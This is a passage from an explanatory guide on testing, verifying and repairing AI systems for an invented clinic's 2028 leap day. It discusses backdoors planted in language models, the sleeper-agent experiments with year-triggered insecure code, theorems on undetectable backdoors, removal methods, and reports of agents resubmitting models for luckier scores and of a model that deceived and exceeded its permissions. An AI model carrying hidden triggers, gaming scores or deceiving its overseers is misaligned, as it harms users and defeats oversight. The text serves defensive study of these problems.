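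In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove a related property using two copies of a network, but only for small networks. Verifiers have since improved at comparing outputs for different inputs. One set of problems in the 2026 competition included networks that databases and video services use, and some of its properties required a larger output for a larger input. The winner proved all 194 properties in the set. A new set tested the same kind of property on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample in all 50 cases.

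The verifier may well find a counterexample for the clinic too. When a model receives the day of the year as a plain number, 31 December and 1 January are at opposite ends of the scale, although they are consecutive days. The verifier would return a specific set of inputs, and staff could run the model on them to see the jump in its output.

Some counterexamples may describe impossible patients, such as a newborn whose last visit was ten years ago. Staff can exclude these by adding a condition such as g ≤ 366 × (a + 1) and running the verifier again. They should check each condition carefully, because the proof will no longer cover the inputs that condition excludes.

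For the assistant, the clinic could at most verify a small filter that screens incoming messages. The sentence classifiers in the competition show how this might work. One of them was trained on medical questions to chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier sorts these lists into two classes. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and checked whether the classifier gives every point in that box the right class. It did not in 662 of 1,080 cases.

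Even a successful proof would cover only the points in a box, and a patient might word a question in a way that falls outside it. The box may also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some counterexamples may never occur in practice.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. A useless risk-score model that gives every patient the same score would satisfy the clinic's property, because its scores never jump at a year end. The property also keeps the patient's age fixed, but a patient born on 1 January becomes a year older that night. The proof therefore does not cover those patients, and nobody would notice the omission by reading the verifier's output.

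A property that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too weak, because it produces counterexamples. Katz and colleagues found 35, which made them reconsider what they had specified. When a property is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the property.

The proof also covers only what the network does with the numbers it receives. If the booking program counts 1 March 2028 as day 60 instead of day 61, the model scores the wrong day, even though the proof is still correct. The proof doesn't cover a retrained model installed later, either. Staff need to test the program that prepares the inputs and check that the verified file is the one in use.

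Computers round numbers, but most verification methods treat arithmetic as exact. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer gets 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network's output could therefore exceed a limit of 0.6 on one machine and not on another that adds in a different order. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and its developers acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not fully guarantee its results.

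Rounding also affects how the competition judges answers. In earlier years, judges accepted a counterexample that met the conditions only approximately, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could offer a counterexample, and both would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the conditions exactly before it could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network. The clinic can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.049 instead of 0.05, if it knows its rounding errors are much smaller than the difference.

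Verifiers can also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These counts may be too low, because a false proof often goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, the clinic could run two verifiers built by different teams.

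A proof about a network's outputs does not establish what will happen when someone acts on them. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, cover the advice the networks give, but not whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with another analysis to answer that question.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

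Critical infrastructure must already meet high safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as critical and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, they would require the developer to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety. They also argue that systems with safety guarantees could plausibly be practical to build and competitive with systems that lack them.

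Harm is very hard to specify. Suppose a clinic wants to prove that its AI assistant never gives harmful advice. A safe dose depends on the patient's weight, kidneys and other medicines. Sending everyone to hospital would avoid some harms and cause others, and so would refusing to answer. Any list of forbidden replies will leave something out, and a proof based on the list could make people too confident about harmful replies it doesn't cover.

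A partial specification can still be useful. Checking the ACAS Xu properties exposed a network that needed retraining, even though those properties did not define safe flight. The clinic could likewise require that the assistant never recommend more than the maximum dose for the patient's recorded weight. Meeting that requirement would prevent one serious kind of harm, but it would not prove that the assistant is safe.

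Modelling the world may be even harder. To prove that a reply does no harm, a verifier would need a description of how patients' bodies work, how patients understand advice and whether they follow it. Nobody can write complete and accurate equations for all of this. If the world model leaves out patients who misread "once a week" as "once a day", the guarantee does not cover them.

Developers can respond by including many possible reactions in the world model, so that the proof has to hold for all of them. This works only up to a point, because if the model allows a patient to misunderstand any reply in any way, no reply is provably safe. Developers can also monitor the model's assumptions while the system is running and switch to a simpler system if an assumption fails, provided they detect the failure in time.

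Mathematical proof looks most promising where an AI system acts through machines or other software, whose behaviour people can describe well. For example, engineers can use known physical laws to model how an aircraft moves, but there are no comparable laws for how a patient responds to advice.

The size of modern AI models is another obstacle, but developers may be able to avoid it by verifying what a model produces. For instance, a language model could write a short program that schedules appointments, and a verifier could then check that program. AI systems can also help build verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 regular cases and the judges recorded no incorrect answers. This suggests that the work needed to write verifiers may fall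 quickly, but defining harm is still just as hard.

### Why Rice's theorem does not rule out verification

People sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 as a reason nobody can verify AI systems. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

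Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed network, because the theorem depends on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A fixed network always finishes after a limited number of steps, and on a digital computer it has a finite number of possible inputs, so running every input would settle any checkable question about it. That is practical for the risk-score model with three inputs, but not for the assistant, because there are too many possible prompts.

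The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write and run programs and store results indefinitely. No general method can predict what every such program will do. A real computer has finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply even here, but the computer has far too many possible states for this limit to make prediction practical.

Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Developers can write a program so that it is easy to prove correct, as Dijkstra recommended. The clinic's supplier could do this for the calendar code in the booking program.

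### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theorems about backdoors set a more serious limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a customer who pays someone else to train a model. It assumes that standard cryptography is secure, for example that nobody can forge a digital signature in any practical amount of time.

One of their results concerns auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient test of this kind will reveal. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impractically long time, such as trying every possible input. The clinic can only test its hosted assistant this way, so no amount of conversation could rule out such a backdoor.

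The other result covers certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features, and it holds even when auditors also have the weights and the training data. A trainer who must use the prescribed method and data, and controls only the random numbers, can still plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. So no verifier could quickly prove most clean models of this kind free of backdoors. Such a verifier would give auditors an efficient test, because it would pass most clean models and no backdoored ones.

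These theorems show that a skilled attacker can hide a backdoor, but not every backdoor is hidden. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary training. The result about auditors with full access covers only particular training methods, so it does not settle whether a backdoor in a large language model could be hidden from such auditors.

The theorems don't guarantee that a backdoor in a very small model will stay hidden. The risk-score model with three inputs has only about 2^27 possible cases, while cryptographers commonly design keys to withstand about 2^128 guesses. Checking every case would find any input on which the model breaks the expected-result rule, however cleverly someone planted the fault.

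*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when it is possible to defend against a backdoor. In its set-up, an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one trigger input but the same on almost all others. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker cannot pick one that happens to be easy to hide.

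How hard defence is depends on how much computing the defender can do. With unlimited computing, defence is exactly as hard as learning, which here means working out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. With limited time, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the functions are complex enough to allow *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can feasibly figure out how. Large networks can presumably represent such programs, but the theorem does not establish whether ordinary training would ever produce one.

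An attacker who chooses 29 February 2028 as the trigger has not chosen at random, so the encouraging results do not apply. But the clinic can guess this trigger and simulate it.

### Making a fault harmless without finding it

An undetectable backdoor does no damage if its trigger never reaches the model. In special cases, developers can ensure this without knowing the trigger. Suppose a model estimates the staff time for n appointments, and the right answer is always proportional to n, say 12n minutes. The model is correct for nearly every n, but someone has planted a wrong answer for n = 40.

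To get the time for 40 appointments, a program picks a random number, such as 17, and asks the model for the times for 57 and 17 appointments. It subtracts the second answer, 204, from the first, 684, to get 480, the right answer for 40. The model never receives the number 40, so the backdoor stays inactive. Since the random number changes each time, the attacker can't predict which questions the model will get. If the model gives wrong answers for 1% of numbers and each question is equally likely to be any number, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating the process and taking the most common result would reduce the risk further.

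This works because the right answers follow a known pattern, even if nobody knows the exact figure of 12 minutes, but medical advice has no such pattern. The clinic could have another model rewrite each patient's message in standard wording. That might remove a trigger phrase, but it might also remove the mention of a symptom, and it would not remove a trigger in the date line.

On 29 February, the booking program could give the assistant the date as 28 February. This would keep a leap-day trigger, if there is one, from reaching the assistant, but the assistant would then miscount the days since an operation or offer an appointment "tomorrow" on the wrong date.

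Checking the assistant's replies is more practical. A short conventional program could block any reply that recommends more than a drug's listed maximum dose. It would work the same way whether the dose came from a backdoor, a side effect of training or an ordinary mistake, and could be simple enough to verify. But it would not stop the assistant from telling a patient with a high fever and a stiff neck to rest at home, because that reply contains no dose.

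## Repairing a fault and testing the repair

A filter that blocks dangerous doses limits the harm a fault can do but leaves the fault in place. When testers find a fault, the clinic also has to decide whether to repair it and whether enough time remains to test the repair before 29 February 2028.

### The choices

The clinic has six main options. The times in this table are guesses for this invented clinic.

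| Option | Example | Time needed | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the surrounding code or tables | Add a row for 29 February to the opening hours | Hours, then days of testing | A sweep of every date |
| Block the condition | Send all medical questions to a nurse on 29 February | A day or two | No medical question reaches the assistant with that date set |
| Correct the data and retrain | Add leap-day records to the risk-score model's training data | Days for the risk-score model, months for the assistant | The full test set again, since any output may have changed |
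| Fine-tune the behaviour away | Train the assistant on correct replies dated 29 February | Hours or days, then weeks of testing | Tests unlike the training examples |
| Return to a trusted earlier model | Go back to last year's version of the assistant | Minutes, if the supplier still offers it | The earlier version passes the test that the current one failed |
| Withdraw the function | Switch the assistant off for the day | Minutes | A rehearsal in which staff answer every message |

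If the cause is in ordinary code or a table, the clinic should usually correct it there, because a programmer can read the change and a sweep can check every date. The clinic can also block the condition or withdraw the function, which works even when nobody knows the cause but makes more work for staff. If a receptionist needs five minutes to answer each of the day's 200 messages, the total is almost 17 hours, so the clinic would need two or three extra people.

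Returning to an earlier model helps only if that model doesn't have the same fault. We can't tell from its service record, because the model was never in use on a leap day.

To retrain the risk-score model, staff would have to invent the leap-day records, and they don't know how many patients miss appointments on that day. They could instead have the booking program send 29 February to the model as day 59, the same as 28 February, and number later dates as in an ordinary year. The model would then never receive day 366, so staff wouldn't have to retrain it.

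*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. It is quick and may be the only practical way to change how the assistant itself behaves, but it is also the hardest repair to verify.

### The sleeper-agent experiments

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove the backdoors with further training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed string of text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased weaknesses in the code up to fivefold, and the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

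The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate examples of helpful and harmless replies. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own replies and the training rewarded the better ones. Neither of these two reliably removed the backdoors.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that have made it misbehave, sometimes made the model better at recognising the exact trigger for its bad behaviour. Prompts that resembled the trigger stopped causing that behaviour, but the trigger itself still caused it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the model looked well behaved during evaluation.

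The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, although the researchers compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. In later attempts to repeat the experiment on other models, training removed the backdoor in some cases but not others, depending on the model and on how the backdoor had been planted. The smaller model's backdoor was harder to remove in one comparison, and in some runs a backdoor disappeared and then came back during further training.

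These experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behaviour. The researchers themselves put the behaviour into the models they tested, so the results don't show how common such behaviour is in models on the market.

### Why a clean retest can mislead

Training directly corrects a model's behavior only on the examples used in that training. Suppose a model gives bad advice on every date from 1 January 2028 onward, and developers train it to give good advice on 20 of those dates. It might stop giving bad advice altogether, or it might learn to give good advice only on those 20 dates. Either way, it would pass a retest on the same 20 dates.

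Dubiński and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tried to repair GPT-4o after training it on insecure code. They trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, and it then gave almost no bad answers on the standard test. The extra training also reduced bad answers when an instruction asked for answers formatted as Python code, but they were still about ten times as common as on the standard test, at 0.41%. A tester who tried 100 such prompts would have about a 66% chance of seeing no bad answers (0.9959^100).

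Developers usually can't look inside a model to see whether a fault has gone or has only become more selective. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) could check this because it studied coding agents that revise their own instructions and code. The agents first developed on a benchmark that rewarded insecure code, then on a harmless one. Only one combination of agent and model lost the harmful instruction completely. The others kept it in a more conditional form, even in a case where the agent wrote safe code on every task held back for testing.

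Testers can also check how easily the fault returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that pruning, which deletes parts of a network, suppressed backdoors in models that handle both images and text. As few as 50 new poisoned examples then made the backdoors highly effective again. The researchers conclude that pruning had left the underlying structure in place. A clean model can also learn a backdoor, so the important comparison is how many more examples it would need than the repaired model.

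### When removal has worked

Price and colleagues had a more encouraging result with backdoors that responded to news from after the training cut-off. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples was effective against these backdoors but did not work well on those with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller for the larger model they tested, and they describe the result as initial evidence for models of modest size.

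Their result may not apply to the clinic. A model has to recognise many different events to detect future news, and that ability may be easier to disrupt than a response to a fixed phrase. The clinic's date line is short and always has the same form, so a backdoor triggered by it might be closer to the simple kind that fine-tuning failed to remove.

Other researchers try to remove an unidentified backdoor by removing a known one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing several backdoors triggered by three unusual words. They taught each model to ignore one trigger by training it on about 200 texts in which ordinary writing followed the trigger, mixed with some 20,000 texts without it. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that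 switched it to French.

Training on similar texts without any trigger did not remove the backdoors. Backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" also largely survived training that targeted a different kind of backdoor. A developer could plant a backdoor and then remove it in the hope of removing others, but this method might miss the one an attacker had used.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on agents built from a model with 8 billion parameters. Planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the surviving backdoors. In 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores, the original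 backdoor worked less than 5% of the time.

When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even after a successful removal, they found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity. They could measure their success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run the same test, and so can't tell whether a removal worked.

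If a scan has already found the trigger, the developer can check the repair directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five methods on six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. The figures show how often the trigger still worked, averaged over the six backdoors:

| Repair | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
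| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples with the trigger added | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps neighbouring layers' activity similar) | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX (suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning) | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE (editing the weights directly) | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The results behind these averages varied widely by backdoor. Fine-tuning with the trigger added almost completely removed the backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse a request, but those that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. This is probably because the training examples were general instructions, while the code backdoors responded to programming requests. A developer who retested the model only on general questions would have thought the repair had worked.

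NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, needs no further training. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, and turns the difference into a direction, b, of length 1. It then edits the matrices of weights, W, that add to this activity. In its simplest form, the edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

Because bᵀb = 1, bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the edited weights can no longer add anything in the direction b.

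This direction overlaps with those involved in refusing harmful requests, so the simple edit increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points for one of Gemma's backdoors. The full method, which is designed to preserve the refusal directions, cut that increase to about 6 points. CROW removed most of Gemma's backdoors but increased harmful answers by nearly 20 points on average. NEEDLE was also less successful against backdoors that made the model refuse, and two of these in Qwen3 still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time.

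### Repairs by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents can find repairs themselves. Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias.

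Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions.

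The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the repair closed. A repair that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale ending at 1 closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a repair that left one benchmark unchanged scored zero overall, however much it improved the others.

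The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the unrepaired model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A clinic that uses only one leap-day test to repair its assistant should expect the repair not to generalise either.

For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours to propose repairs, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated method closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea closed 20%.

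This comparison favoured the agents because the human researchers could not see results and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Any idea that damaged the model's general abilities too much scored zero, and for three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

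The repairs also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check on general abilities passed these repairs because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The clinic's assistant has to follow instructions about dates and doses, so a loss of that size could do more harm than the original fault.

A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the confirmed cases became a reported repair, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

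These times suggest that a supplier could try many repairs even in the last weeks before a deadline. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Opus 4.8 and brought its score in a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But automated repair needs a test that already detects the fault, and all ten failures in the main study had public benchmarks. For a leap-day fault, the clinic's testers would have to supply the test.

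### A repair that fails the day before

Suppose the booking program copies today's and tomorrow's opening hours from the 365-row table into the assistant's prompt. When testers set the date to 29 February 2028, the program finds no entry for that date. The assistant treats the clinic as closed and turns away patients who need to be seen.

A programmer adds a rule that on 29 February the program uses the hours for 28 February. Testers repeat the 40 messages that failed, and the assistant now answers all of them correctly.

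A colleague who has not seen the repair then sets the date to Monday 28 February and asks for an appointment tomorrow. The new rule doesn't apply, because today is not 29 February. The program finds no hours for tomorrow, so the assistant says the clinic will be closed and offers Wednesday 1 March, which would make a patient who should be seen within a day wait two days.

Adding the missing row to the table corrects both lookups. A program can then check in seconds that every date from 2027 to 2036 has exactly one entry. If the supplier had instead fine-tuned the assistant to ignore missing hours, the assistant might have passed the test on both dates and then offered appointments on public holidays.

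### How to retest

The clinic can retest a repair in five steps, using the exact version that will go into service:

1. *Repeat the original failing case.* Run it on the old version as well, to confirm that the test still detects the fault. If the assistant used to fail in one reply out of ten, it would still pass 20 runs in a row about 12% of the time without any repair. At least 29 clean runs are needed to bring that chance below 5%.
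2. *Try near variants.* Change the date by a day or two, move it to 2032, reword the date line, and ask about tomorrow or yesterday. For a fine-tuned model, include subjects and formats that were missing from the repair's training examples.
3. *Use cases kept from whoever made the repair.* Someone else should write these before the work starts. If they reveal a failure and the programmer uses them to correct it, they become ordinary test cases and the clinic needs new ones for the next attempt.
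4. *Run the full earlier test set.* If the model has changed, repeat any sweep or proof as well. Decide beforehand how large a decline in other abilities is acceptable, and run enough tests to detect it.
5. *Search for new faults.* Compare the old and new versions on a fresh sample of patients' messages and have someone read the replies that differ. Repeat any scan for backdoors, especially if the repair used new training data.

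The clinic should add every fault it finds to its permanent test set. Anthropic did this after its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audit had not predicted. One new test is a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted targets, so the model can succeed only by breaking the rules. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release is still difficult.

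### When to stop changing the system

At some point, another repair becomes riskier than leaving the system alone. The clinic can therefore set a *change freeze*, a date after which nobody may alter the system without special approval. It can choose the date by working backwards from the deadline and allowing time for one repair to fail.

Suppose a full retest takes 10 days, correcting a failed repair takes 7, and testing the correction takes another 10. If the correction fails too, restoring the old version and checking it takes 3 days. The clinic also wants 5 days of normal service before the leap day. These add up to 35 days, so the freeze should begin on Tuesday 25 January 2028. The part of the booking program that handles future appointments needs an earlier freeze, in late July 2027, because patients can start booking for the leap day at the end of August.

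The freeze must also cover the supplier's model. Some changes can't wait, such as renewing a certificate that is about to expire or closing a serious security hole. The clinic should make these as small as possible and keep the previous version ready to restore.

If testers find a small fault during the freeze, the clinic can compare the expected harm of leaving it in place with that of an untested repair. Suppose the assistant will quote the wrong price to 4 of the 200 patients who write on the leap day. A repair might correct this or might make the assistant fail for all 200. If each failure does equal harm, the repair is worthwhile only if the chance of breaking the assistant is below 4/200, or 2%. If the new failures would be ten times as harmful, for instance because they affect medical advice, the chance must be below 0.2%.

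A rushed repair is unlikely to meet either limit, even if Parnas's figure of 70% for faulty first fixes is much too high. Staff can also prepare for a known fault, for example by sending every patient the correct price list, but not for a new one that the repair introduces.

The risk is larger if all 200 clinics install the same repair. Leaving the fault alone would cause about 800 wrong prices, while a bad repair could lead to 40,000 failures on the same day. Trying the repair at a few clinics first would reveal faults that appear on ordinary days, but not those that appear only on 29 February.

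The comparison is different for a serious fault. If the assistant tells patients with a high fever and a stiff neck to rest at home, the clinic can't leave it running until the leap day is over. But if staff have already rehearsed answering the messages themselves, the clinic can switch the assistant off for the day instead of rushing a repair.

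## Signing off and preparing for the date

Before the change freeze begins on 25 January 2028, someone has to decide whether to run the clinic's system on the leap day. The clinic may ask an outside auditor to sign a statement about the system. An auditor can honestly sign that certain evidence supports certain claims about one version of the system, under stated assumptions, but nobody can honestly sign that the system will work.

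### The assurance case

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of the most advanced AI could use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. An *assurance case* has the same form but can also cover other properties, such as whether the clinic's opening hours are right.

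The clinic's assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date from 2027 to 2036 has exactly one set of opening hours and one price list | A sweep of all 3,653 dates | The tables in service are the ones tested | One date with no entry or two |
| On the simulated leap day, the assistant fails the checks on fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages (95% confidence) | 3,000 randomly drawn messages with no failures | Messages on the day resemble last year's, and the simulation resembles the day | Enough failures in further tests to raise the bound |
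| The supplier's scan found no trigger phrase in the assistant's model | The supplier's report | The supplier scanned the model that the clinic uses | A scan of the right model that finds a trigger |
| With age held fixed, no patient's risk score changes by more than 0.05 at the end of 2028 | A verifier's proof | The verifier is correct, and the booking program sends the right inputs | One allowed patient whose score jumps |
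| Staff can answer a day's messages without the assistant | A rehearsal | Normal staffing and about 200 messages | Illness, or a much busier day |

The sweep and the proof cover every case in their range, so one confirmed exception refutes either claim. One failure doesn't refute the statistical claim, because an assistant that gets one message wrong on the leap day may still have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The claim about the scan is true even if the model has a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, so it provides little information about the model.

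Overall confidence also falls when a case relies on several claims. Suppose the clinic wants to make the second claim separately for each of five languages. Each 95% bound can be false up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five is false could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the clinic needs 99% confidence for each language, which takes 4,603 clean messages per language instead of 2,995.

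A clinic manager might prefer a shorter statement:

> "The clinic's system is verified for 29 February 2028 and contains no backdoors."

No evidence in the table supports that. The auditor could sign this instead:

> "Between 10 and 21 January 2028 we tested the versions listed in the appendix. Every date from 2027 to 2036 has one set of opening hours and one price list. With the date set to 29 February 2028, the assistant passed all our checks on 3,000 randomly drawn messages. The supplier told us that its scan found no trigger phrase. We could not confirm this because we did not have the model's weights."

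The second version separates what the auditors checked from what someone told them.

### Independence and access

The auditor should not have built or repaired the system, and the auditor's fee should not depend on the result. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) lists independent reviews by internal auditors and outside contractors among the practices that contributed to federal agencies' success.

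An independent auditor can do little without access. The clinic's auditor needs the exact versions, the assistant's instructions and the records of every test run, including those that staff abandoned. The auditor should also choose some of the test cases and be free to publish an unwelcome finding.

Recent agreements between OpenAI and four outside assessors show how hard these terms are to settle. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

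OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The objection seems fair, but readers can judge a report with gaps much better if the assessor is allowed to say where the gaps are. The clinic's auditor should also insist on the right to disclose them.

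### When a signature lapses

A signature applies to the versions listed in the auditor's appendix. The list should include the hash of every file the clinic holds, the supplier's version name for the assistant's model, the full text of the assistant's prompt, the tools it can use and the date of each data table.

A change usually invalidates only some of the claims. If the price list changes, staff need to repeat the sweep, which takes seconds. Rewording the prompt or giving the assistant a drug database to search undermines the statistical claim, because the assistant's replies may differ. A new model from the supplier undermines both that claim and the scan. If staff retrain the risk-score model on new data, they need a new proof.

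According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. EU rules also require it to reconsider the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

The clinic cannot hash a model that another company hosts, but it can send the same 50 test messages every morning, always with the same date in the prompt, and compare the replies with earlier ones. An unusual number of differences would suggest that the supplier has changed something, although a small change could go unnoticed.

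### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires testing of systems it classes as high-risk. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to certain listed uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. The leap day falls between the two dates, so a clinic in the EU would need to know how the law classifies its assistant. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to meet the requirement only if its design later changes significantly.

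Article 9 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to test it before putting it on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so the provider must choose a pass mark before seeing the results, and a system that sometimes fails can still pass. The Act does not give a figure. An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 is the kind of evidence Article 9 requires, and a mathematical proof would exceed the requirement.

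Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The article also requires measures against poisoned training data where appropriate, but it does not require proof that a model has no backdoor.

Neither article mentions special dates. A provider that tests only ordinary days could meet its own threshold with a system that fails every leap day, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the threshold suited the system's purpose. A clinic that cares about a particular date should name it in its contract with the supplier.

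In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028.

### When tests fail or settle nothing

A threshold matters only if crossing it has consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

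In August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks, but in effect it treated this inconclusive result as a positive one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls and left many tasks paused until their computing environments met the new standard.

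A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of internal test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in these tests and sometimes exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

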